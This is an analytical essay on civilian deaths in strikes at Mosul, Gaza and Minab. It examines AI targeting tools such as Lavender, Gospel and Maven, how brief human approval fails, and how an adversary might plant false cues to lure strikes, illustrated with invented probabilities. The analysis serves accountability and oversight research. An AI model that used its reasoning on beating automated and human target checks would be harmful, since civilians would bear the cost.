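The Pentagon released two minutes of this video on 21 April, cut from more than an hour of surveillance footage. Military Times reported that officials conceded the video "cannot portray intent" and that they could not be certain the people in it were hostages. US forces had seen the civilians enter the building and had not struck it, and nobody outside knew what happened to them.

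Other reports support the claim that ISIS trapped civilians in dangerous buildings. The coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, said that Iraqi forces had found two houses rigged with explosives, with 45 hostages in one and 25 in the other (Department of Defense transcripts, 2017). A UN report archived by UNHCR says that on 23 March soldiers rescued 18 people from the basement of a booby-trapped house in al-Jadidah, where ISIS had locked them up for three days. UN News' *Mosul* (2017) reports that an air strike in another neighbourhood on 22 March killed a seven-year-old girl in a house that ISIS had reportedly filled with local people and used for firing rocket-propelled grenades.

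These incidents are good evidence that ISIS was willing to let captives die. They are weaker evidence that it hoped for air strikes, because fighters who shoot from a house full of prisoners may instead be counting on the prisoners to deter a strike.

ISIS exploited civilian deaths, posting pictures of dead women and children on social media every day, according to Hennessy-Fiske and Hennigan (2017), in *"Daesh" Traps People in Homes and Uses Snipers to Draw Airstrikes*. The al-Jadidah deaths also brought it some military relief, which it would have gained whether or not it had planned them. Within weeks, Iraqi and US officials said they would slow the offensive and carry out fewer air strikes, Chappell (2017) reported. Gibbons-Neff cites Airwars data showing that coalition sorties over Mosul fell sharply in April.

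### A claim that helps the side that dropped the bomb

Official explanations of the al-Jadidah deaths changed several times in the first weeks, and most blamed ISIS. The coalition acknowledged on 25 March that it had struck ISIS fighters at the location at Iraq's request (CJTF-OIR's *Allegation of civilian casualties in West Mosul* (2017)). Rudaw reported that the Iraqi military denied an air strike had killed the people in the house and cited experts who had found no sign of one. A CTS colonel said in IBTimes UK's *US-led coalition air strikes that killed scores of civilians in Mosul* that the aircraft hit a car bomb, which destroyed the houses.

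On 28 March Townsend said there was "at least a fair chance" that the coalition was responsible. He said he did not know whether the civilians had been gathered in the house by the enemy, but "it sure looks like they were". The same day, the UN reported witness accounts that ISIS had forced at least 140 people inside. Two months later, Isler's investigation for the coalition contradicted this claim, which had been the main basis for holding ISIS responsible for the victims' presence.

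Outsiders had little chance to correct the account in the meantime. On 26 March, Iraqi forces turned Human Rights Watch away from the area, citing the prime minister's orders, and told journalists who had got in to leave within 30 minutes. The head of Mosul's local council said security forces had barred her from west Mosul after she accused the coalition of a massacre, though she also thought ISIS was using snipers to set traps.

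Another possible explanation, less comfortable for the coalition, was that it had made air strikes quicker to authorise in December 2016, partly by dropping the requirement for its strike cell in Baghdad to clear each one. Human Rights Watch feared that this left less time and information for checking whether civilians were present. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Townsend acknowledged "minor adjustments" to the rules of engagement but said they had played no part at al-Jadidah. Isler's account shows that the cell in Erbil did review the request, but not whether a second cell with more time would have checked for civilians downstairs.

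Military Times described the video's release as the latest in a series of efforts to blame ISIS, rather than errant US strikes, for the rise in civilian deaths. It counted at least seven senior defence officials who had spoken publicly about the allegations. Blaming ISIS let Isler accept responsibility for the air strike on the coalition's behalf while saying that its bomb had not caused the collapse or the deaths inside.

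The US military's claim that the strike was baited is self-serving, but there are reasons to take it seriously. The coalition changed how it used drones and watched buildings more carefully before striking, which would have been odd if it had invented the danger. Isler also published a finding that contradicted the coalition's top commander. However, both facts are also consistent with the military sincerely believing in the trap but being mistaken about this house.

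Later inquiries have not settled the matter. Amnesty could not verify that there was a second explosion. It argued that even if there was one, a 500-pound bomb was excessive against two snipers on "a building full of civilians". The officer who approved the strike did not know that the building was full, so the argument depends on whether he should have suspected it. Amnesty also found that groups of 15 to 100 people often sheltered in a single west Mosul home, which is some evidence that he should have.

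The November 2017 UN report recorded 461 civilians killed by air strikes during the fight for west Mosul, but in almost every case the UN could not determine whose aircraft were responsible. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* has a separate, contested entry for local claims of as many as 230 or even 520 deaths at al-Jadidah, and notes that these totals may combine several days of violence.

Three days earlier, on 14 March 2017, a coalition strike killed 27 civilians near Mosul, as the coalition conceded in 2019. Airwars lists the strike's own blast as the cause. A large death toll is therefore poor evidence of a trap, though the earlier strike does not explain the crater at the back of Abu Tawfiq's house.

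### The reviewers saw the snipers and missed the families

According to the official account, everyone who reviewed the al-Jadidah strike was right about the target, which makes it different from many other mistakes in the same air war. The New York Times obtained the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, including one from Ramadi in 2015. US forces there saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into an ISIS position and bombed the building. Better recognition might have prevented that strike, but at al-Jadidah even a perfect sniper detector would only have meant that the same strike request reached Erbil sooner.

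The reviewers needed to know about the rest of the house, but their information had gaps. CTS observers could see the rear, where the snipers were, but not all of the front. Cloud had interrupted drone coverage on 15 and 16 March. Past reports of where civilians lived were of limited use because ISIS had spent a week moving families from street to street. A register of schools and hospitals would not have helped, since the house was a private home.

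There were also hints that people might be inside. The coalition had watched ISIS expel families from homes in the district, and those families would have needed shelter elsewhere. Aircraft had dropped leaflets with instructions for Mosul's residents to stay indoors. The Quint reported that Iraqi troops had seen civilians leaving the building in the days before the strike. This account is hard to reconcile with Isler's written finding that neither the CTS observers nor coalition intelligence had seen civilians enter or use the building.

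Observers should have taken little reassurance from a house that looked empty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the houses in the district held families, and that observers with a partial view would notice people at an occupied house 40% of the time. If they saw nobody, the chance that the house was occupied would still be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. Watching for longer and from more angles would lower that chance by raising the 40%, but better software for finding snipers would not change it.

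The coalition had that kind of view in a later incident. The Jordan Times' *Civilians complicate final phase of Mosul campaign* describes US advisers watching a drone feed as ISIS fighters locked civilians in a house, fired from its windows and planned to slip into the building next door. "They were trying to bait us into destroying this building," said Lieutenant Colonel James Browning. Nobody called in a strike. Browning was inferring the fighters' intent, but he knew civilians were inside because the advisers had seen them go in. If the feed had started a few minutes later, it would have shown only gunmen at a window.

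## Gaza since 2023: brief human approval of machine-suggested targets

In Gaza, software suggested many of the people and places that Israel bombed, whereas in Mosul soldiers had spotted the snipers and officers had passed the request along. Some Israeli intelligence officers have said they approved the software's suggestions within seconds. The war began in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and killed around 1,200 people. Gaza's health authorities have since counted more than 73,000 Palestinian dead (Balmer, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, 2026).

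Nobody has produced public evidence that Hamas deceived the software into suggesting civilians as targets. But the war provides the best-documented example of the human review that a planted cue would have to pass.

### What Gospel and Lavender suggested

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests physical targets such as tunnels and rockets. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems in late 2024, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. The algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produce coordinates. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets.

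The main gain was speed. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score. Both are weak evidence, because civilians may share a group with a militant relative or neighbour, and the war drove most people in Gaza from their homes.

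*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, first revealed the Lavender program to the public. The officers said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the military could bomb them after they entered their family homes.

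### Twenty seconds or a thorough check

The two best-known figures about Lavender come from Abraham's sources. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the military knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, a Guardian article that drew on the same interviews, quotes an officer who said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

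At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Many more civilians than that were at risk, because even a correctly identified militant might be at home with his family when the bomb fell.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In an article last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to break international law. It says analysts identify targets, authorised intelligence officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

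| Point in dispute | What insiders told reporters | What the IDF maintains |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
| What the analyst checks | At times, only that the target is male | More than the software's output, which can never be the sole basis for a target |
| Time per target | Anything from 20 seconds to five hours | No figure |
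| What approval amounts to | Often a "rubber stamp" | A commander's decision after separate intelligence approval |

The two accounts would conflict much less if the insiders were describing practice and the military was describing its rules. The military also denies that a machine acts alone, but Abraham's sources did not allege this. They described people approving targets in a hurry. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who consider the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. They might be right about the procedure even if some officers skipped the later parts.

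In a 2024 statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military said it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This contradicts the three people who told the Post about Lavender's scores, since they described a system that does this.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

The Post's investigation supports Abraham's on the main point, that checks became weaker under pressure. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people told the Post that at the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another source said, "In the beginning of the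 war, they cut the work in half," and "then they sometimes cut all the work."

The same investigation found that vetting a suggestion from either system could take from three minutes to five hours. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of one stage of the war, and the evidence does not show that it was the standard review time.

The documentary *NAZA*, which opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, uses interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the military's term for expected civilian deaths. According to Balmer, the soldiers said that picking up the phrase "daddy's home" on a child's hacked phone was enough to trigger an air strike. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026) that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The army rejected the testimonies (CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies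 in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026)).

Abraham co-directed the film, so it adds witnesses to the earlier reporting but is not an independent check on it. The 10% error rate still depends on his anonymous sources. Outside analysts, including Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, have to work from such accounts. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

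### What this process would do with a planted cue

A review that checks only whether the target is male would let through any planted cue that pointed to a man, because the reviewer doesn't examine why the software chose him. The military's written procedure is much better, since it requires an analyst to examine the basis of a suggestion from Gospel independently. But the IDF describes this as a check of the sources behind the suggestion, with additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who went back to the same intercepted call or satellite image would find the same planted cue.

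The old two-source rule would have offered more protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human source wrongly supports a false suggestion one time in five. If analysts need two independent sources, about 40 of every 1,000 false suggestions will pass. With one source, 200 will pass, and with none, all 1,000. More than 40 would pass under the two-source rule if the same deception could mislead both sources.

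Lavender's reported 10% error rate is a poor guide to how it would handle deception because, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to cause those errors. The software might do far worse against signals that someone had arranged to mislead it, and a few such cases would hardly change the overall rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it, so a deception that worked once might work again.

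Some of the software also misinterpreted ordinary conversation when no enemy was trying to deceive it. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and one person told the Post that the system could not distinguish coded conversations from those about actual fruit. An internal audit found that some language tools could not process key slang correctly.

Senior commanders would have struggled to catch such errors because their daily reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. A commander who knew a finding came from image recognition could at least have asked what the image showed.

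The reported limits on civilian deaths also mean that a deceiver might not need to hide the civilians. The officer who approved the bomb at al-Jadidah could not see the families there. Soldiers told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that in Gaza the military would accept about 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-level Hamas member. Under such a limit, a lure could succeed even if the attacker knew a family was in the house, as long as the attacker believed one person there was a militant.

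Hamas had little reason to try, though, because it had no shortage of real civilian deaths to publicise.

### The cloth over the camera at Nasser Hospital

On 25 August 2025, Israeli tank fire hit an external staircase at Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, killing 22 people, including five journalists. According to FDD's Long War Journal (2025), the military's initial inquiry concluded that troops had identified a camera "positioned by Hamas" to watch them.

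The camera belonged to Reuters, whose investigation, published in L'Orient Today as *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025), found that its cameraman Hussam al-Masri had filmed from the same staircase at least 35 times since May. He often covered the camera with his prayer rug to protect it from heat and dust. An Israeli military official called the rug a towel and said that towels could be used to evade heat sensors. Troops also saw a "towel" on the head of someone sitting nearby, which was apparently the headscarf of Mariam Dagga, a journalist who worked for AP.

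This review took much longer than 20 seconds. The official said troops had tracked suspicious behaviour for days and compared it with other intelligence, but did not elaborate. Watching the drone feed for longer seems to have led them to a second misreading that supported the first. They needed information from another source, and it was easy to find. Al-Masri's camera was broadcasting live on the day the drone filmed it. AP journalists also used the staircase, and their agency had repeatedly told the army that they worked at the hospital. The head of nursing said the army regularly phoned the hospital's director about patient numbers and supplies.

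A year later, a soldier who knew about the military's internal discussions said the military had found no evidence linking the camera to Hamas (AP's *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike* (2026)). The military did not address the allegation and said it was still examining the incident.

There were reasons to be wary of a camera at Nasser, though none of them connects al-Masri's camera to Hamas. A Hamas official told Reuters that the group filmed its attacks on soldiers, but did not say it used cameras to plan them. In 2026 Doctors Without Borders suspended some of its work at the hospital for several months after patients and staff reported armed, masked men in parts of the building.

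Human approval did not work as the rules intended either. Troops who were not under attack needed permission from the head of Southern Command to strike a civilian site, and the military official told Reuters that they did not have it. AP sources said that a high-ranking officer had approved a precision weapon and that, after a drone attack failed, the division commander approved another method. Both accounts could be true if nobody took the plan to Southern Command. It is unclear who decided to use tank shells.

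The misreading of the cloth can explain only the first strike, which killed al-Masri and one other person. The military has not explained the second strike, which killed the other 20 people nine minutes later, after rescuers and journalists had rushed to the staircase.

The Nasser strike resembled a lured strike in that it hit civilians after troops mistook an innocent object for a sign of the enemy. But no one was trying to deceive the troops. Al-Masri covered his camera to keep it cool, and there is no evidence that Hamas wanted the attack. Neither Reuters nor AP describes any role for AI. The case shows that people can make this kind of error without software, and that watching a site for days does not necessarily correct it.

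### Approval as legitimation

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The law of war applies to each attack separately. If an officer approves each one, every strike can look lawful on paper while nobody judges the bombardment as a whole. The approval makes the machine's choice count as a human judgement, even if the officer added almost nothing to it. Abraham's sources similarly said they treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision".

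The essay cites an account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had struck 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

This exchange suggests that the army wanted approved targets before it bombed, and software that supplied them quickly would have removed an obstacle. It is weaker evidence for the other part of Ben Daniel's argument, that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. That claim is harder to accept, because air forces destroyed whole cities long before anyone had such software.

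Having a machine suggest targets may also make killing easier for the person who approves them. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," one officer told Abraham, after saying that everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack.

After a lured strike, the same human approval could help the deceiver. An army whose sentry gun had fired at toy turtles could call it a malfunction, but if an officer had approved the strike, the deceiver could say that a human had looked at a house full of people and chosen to bomb it. In Roblin's experiments, deaths described as intentional reduced support the most.

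### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a partly automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators working with misleading instruments.

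An analyst who approves dozens of names a day is in a similar position. The analyst did not build the software, set its threshold or decide how many civilian deaths to accept. But the analyst's name is on the approval, and after a lured strike the analyst would be the easiest person to blame for missing the planted cue.

The counterargument is that a named approver is better than none. Investigators can question the approver about what they saw, and a court can try them. The approver can also refuse a strike, as the American advisers in Mosul did when they suspected ISIS was baiting them. If the army removed the approver because the review was too short, it would lose the chance of a refusal without making the software more reliable.

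This argument supports giving reviewers enough time and information, but it is less convincing as a defence of what insiders describe in Gaza. The directors of *NAZA* found "virtually no acts of refusal or resistance" among intelligence personnel, though they chose their witnesses, who may not represent the whole service. The record on accountability is mixed. In August 2026 the army announced criminal investigations into the killings of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her family, and of 15 paramedics. It also cleared troops in three attacks that killed aid workers, and a year after the Nasser strike nobody had been held accountable for it.

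Experiments on blame give Elish some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people who was to blame when a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. People put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. A lured strike approved by a careless officer resembles the case where both make mistakes, since the software suggests the wrong target and the officer fails to stop it.

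A study of medical liability suggests that following a machine's advice can also protect a person from blame. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Software had recommended either standard or unusual care, which the doctor had either followed or rejected. When the software recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. A good planted cue would make the target look routine, so an officer who approved the strike might get some of the same protection.

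People higher up may escape blame even more easily. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could avoid punishment for harm more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (Walsh, 2015) found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon was involved, and also assigned some responsibility to its designers and programmers.

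These studies do not show how the public would react to a lured strike, because none included an enemy who caused the error on purpose and most had nothing to do with war. I think they suggest that the approving officer would be most at risk of blame, followed by the officer's commanders and then the software's makers, though convincingly exposing the deceiver could change that order.

### The human-shield accusation

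Israel says that Hamas uses Gaza's civilians as human shields, and Hamas denies it. There is good evidence that armed groups in Gaza operate among civilians. In July 2014 UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, said it had found about 20 rockets hidden in one of its empty schools. AP reports that witnesses have seen Hamas security men controlling access to parts of hospitals during the current war. It also reports that Israel has provided evidence for only some of its claims about hospitals.

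Israeli soldiers in an ITV documentary accused their own side of using human shields too, describing a "protocol" for using Palestinian civilians this way (Trew, *Whistleblower Israeli soldiers describe killing unarmed Palestinians as they ‘demolish’ Gaza*).

In *Human Shields* (2020), Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini argue that armies excuse civilian deaths by accusing the enemy of using human shields, which shifts responsibility to the enemy. In a crowded city, almost everyone lives near something an army might attack. An attacker can therefore call civilians "shields" simply because they stayed at home, even though they did not volunteer and nobody moved them.

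Both sides can be right, since a group may hide rockets in a school while its enemy uses those rockets to explain away deaths in houses that had none. Fighting among civilians does not prove that a group intends to use them as shields, because a group based in a dense city will be near civilians wherever it fights.

The accusation is especially weak for the home strikes that Abraham's sources described. They said the military systematically attacked marked men at home, usually at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. A militant puts his family at risk by sleeping at home, but an army that waits for him to arrive chooses when and where to attack.

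The timing of a claim about a particular victim also helps in judging it. Breaking the Silence describes "retroactive incrimination", in which the military counts dead Palestinians as militants even if they were unarmed. After the Nasser strike, the military said that six of the dead had links to Hamas, but one of the six was not on the hospital's casualty list, and the soldier who spoke to AP said none was the intended target. *Gazawood* cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on a secret intelligence unit, the "legitimation cell", whose job was to find links between Gaza's journalists and Hamas.

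A link discovered after a strike cannot have been the reason for it. Likewise, an army that says it was lured into a strike, as the US military did in Mosul, would need records from before the strike that show the false sign that misled it.

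## Minab, 2026: a school struck through outdated intelligence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 157 people. The strike resulted from an outdated entry in the US military's own databases, which still listed the site as military years after a wall went up between the school and the base next door.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review have told reporters that the strike was an error. No reported finding suggests that Iran disguised the school or wanted the United States to hit it, so this was not a lured strike. But an outdated record and a planted cue can both leave a civilian site labeled as military, and Minab shows how the checks that should correct such a label can fail.

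### The school beside the base

Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on land that was once part of a military compound, near a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning while children were in class. Iranian authorities said the missiles arrived minutes apart and flattened half of the two-storey building, according to a television report carried by WEDU, a US public broadcaster. A few children in the prayer room survived under the rubble. Airwars (2026) records at least 95 people wounded.

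Reported death tolls varied at first. Amnesty International (2026) noted that Iranian authorities had reported 168 dead. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency counted at least 110 schoolchildren among them, though its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls totals 120. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. The prosecutor did not exaggerate the deaths, since a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, fifteen of them six years old.

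### How the old label survived

The most detailed account of the causes is Bloomberg's September 2026 report on an unreleased Pentagon review. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises what the officials said.

By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have divided the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so almost seven years later the correction had still not reached the people who chose the target.

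Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the same investigation, lists late updating of satellite images among the causes. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's account of a CNN report, states that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If that is right, some technical checks worked and people overrode them. But the warnings may have concerned other targets, and a commander who saw the same warning on hundreds of entries might have stopped paying attention to it.

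Nobody whose job was to protect civilians looked at the site before the strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to Erfan, the Pentagon cut the staff working to reduce civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the team at US Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one.

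A team of ten might have caught the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person checking them all in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each, while ten people would have had about seven minutes, enough time to open a recent satellite image. In practice, either would probably have had longer, since planners can vet fixed sites before a war starts. A full team could still have missed the school if it had relied on the same database, but its job would have been to look for civilians, and the football pitch was visible in satellite images.

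### What the software did and did not do

The third reported cause was reliance on AI under time pressure. Staff used Maven, the Palantir-built targeting platform, to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a good case that the error did not originate with its software, since the false label was older than the war and an army working entirely on paper could have bombed the same school. But this does not address the complaint that officers trusted the software to make a check it was not making. This misplaced trust is a failure of training and supervision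 at least as much as of programming.

Accounts also differ on how the school became a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Both could be true if Maven proposed the site and a person accepted it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the question.

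Maven's involvement alone does little to show what caused the strike on the school. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, notes that the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. It was therefore also involved in nearly every correct strike. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes further than the article, which describes three causes that compounded one another.

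### Who blamed whom

Iran blamed the United States and Israel. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that neither had claimed responsibility as of 6 March, although a New York Times investigation had concluded that the United States was most likely responsible. By 9 March President Trump had blamed Iran, AFP reported. When asked that day about evidence of a Tomahawk, he said another country could have fired it, according to TIME (2026).

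When Trump made his accusation, the US military already had reason to know it was wrong. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site, and Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. It is unclear whether anyone had told Trump. As with the Bosnian Serb claims about Markale, the side that fired blamed the side whose people had died.

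This accusation was discredited much faster. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reported on 12 March that a US military investigation had reportedly found that a misguided US strike hit the school. Iran's state broadcaster had displayed missile fragments near the ruins. TIME could not verify where they came from, and an interested party had collected them, as at Olenivka, but experts consulted by the New York Times and CNN thought they were consistent with a Tomahawk. The Pentagon had also published footage of US warships firing Tomahawks at Iran on the day of the strike, so the case against the United States did not depend on Iranian evidence alone.

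The US government has since acknowledged very little. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, said that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, which linked a US missile to the school without accepting responsibility for the deaths. By July, when AP published a reconstruction of the attack, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

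According to WEDU, the Pentagon also said that the school was inside an active military base. This description fits the old database entry better than the satellite images. Having a school so close to a base does put children at risk, but its painted walls and playground markings visibly identified it as a school, which is the opposite of what a planted cue would do.

### What each government did with the deaths

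Iran publicised the funerals heavily. CBS News describes state television footage of crowds weeping over shrouded bodies, and of coffins draped in the national flag, some with photographs of children. A health ministry spokesman called the dead "young child martyrs", and the authorities published a collage of 119 children's faces. State television labelled fragments "the remains of the American missile that landed on the children of Minab school".

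Most of this was true, which made it hard for Washington to answer. But Iran's own restrictions gave the accusation some of the same credibility problems as a false one. An internet blackout made the toll harder to confirm, and foreign reporters needed explicit permission to work, so AFP could not reach the site to check what had happened.

The bigger dispute was over intent. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026), published three days after the strike, suggested that the attackers had probably meant to hit the school. Bloomberg later reported causes that point to an error. But the analyst's lost correction and the years of clear satellite images make the deaths look foreseeable. In Roblin's survey experiments, foreseeable deaths reduced support more than accidental ones did, so Iran could damage the United States without proving that the strike was deliberate.

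American disclosures continued to supply Iranian state media with material. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) presented the leaked findings to an international audience. An adversary that had lured the strike could hardly have expected better publicity. Minab therefore supports the argument that accidents can make lures unnecessary, though Iran had no control over the timing.

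The Trump administration first used the deaths to accuse Iran, then mostly avoided the subject. Its denial of responsibility gave opponents at home a grievance beyond the strike itself. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the military was limiting civilian deaths in Iran and what part AI played in choosing targets. One of them, Sara Jacobs, criticised Trump for blaming Iran without evidence before the investigation was complete. If the administration had admitted the error in the first week, the strike would still have been a scandal, but the administration would have had no false accusation to retract.

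### The UN mission's finding

The most significant legal step so far came on 17 September, when the UN fact-finding mission on Iran published its report. The mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Shalev reports that its investigators had written to Washington three times without reply. The mission can investigate and publish, but it cannot put anyone on trial.

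Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the finding on Minab depends on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually suggests an attack with no specific military target, whereas these missiles hit a particular place that the US database listed as military. The mission has to show that the failure to check was more serious than negligence.

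The same question would arise after a lured strike, because an army that had ignored a warning or skipped a review could be accused of recklessness even if it proved that the enemy had planted the cue.

The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. Iran cannot easily cite the mission as an authority on Minab while dismissing its findings on Iran's treatment of its own people.

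### Central Command's new checks

Central Command changed how it checks targets, although the United States had not formally accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

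These changes respond sensibly to what went wrong at Minab. A deliberate deception would test them differently.

The automatic re-check works best when sources contradict each other. At Minab, it could have compared the database entry with the 2018 image and found a playground where the entry listed a military site. A competent deceiver would try to avoid such contradictions. If the families' warehouse looks like a supply depot in both the drone feed and the latest satellite image, a program comparing them will find no contradiction.

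Updating the intelligence on a target could even help the deceiver. At Minab the old information was wrong and the new information was right, but with a lure the new information may be wrong because the deceiver has recently changed the site's appearance. A rule of always trusting the newest image would have spared the school but allowed a strike on the warehouse. Treating a sudden change from civilian to military use as a reason for another check would be safer, though it would delay some legitimate strikes, since armies do move into civilian buildings during wars.

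Open-source intelligence protects long-established civilian sites better than newly occupied ones. A school that has operated for years leaves many public traces, and a deceiver would struggle to remove them all. Families who moved into a warehouse last week, or into a neighbour's house as in al-Jadidah, may have left none. A deceiver can also post false information, although analysts may find older material that contradicts it.

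As before the strike, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own, so a correction could still get lost between systems, as the analyst's did in 2019. This limit offers some protection against lures, because it also stops the software from replacing a correct civilian record with a false military one. It would be better if a person reviewed proposed corrections quickly and every connected system received the result.

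The changes might also lead reviewers to trust the software more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer catches 60% of false targets. A new software check catches 70% of stale records but only 10% of lures, because deceivers design lures to fool it. If reviewers relax because they think the software has already checked the targets, they catch 10% of either kind. The table assumes that reviewers and software make mistakes independently.

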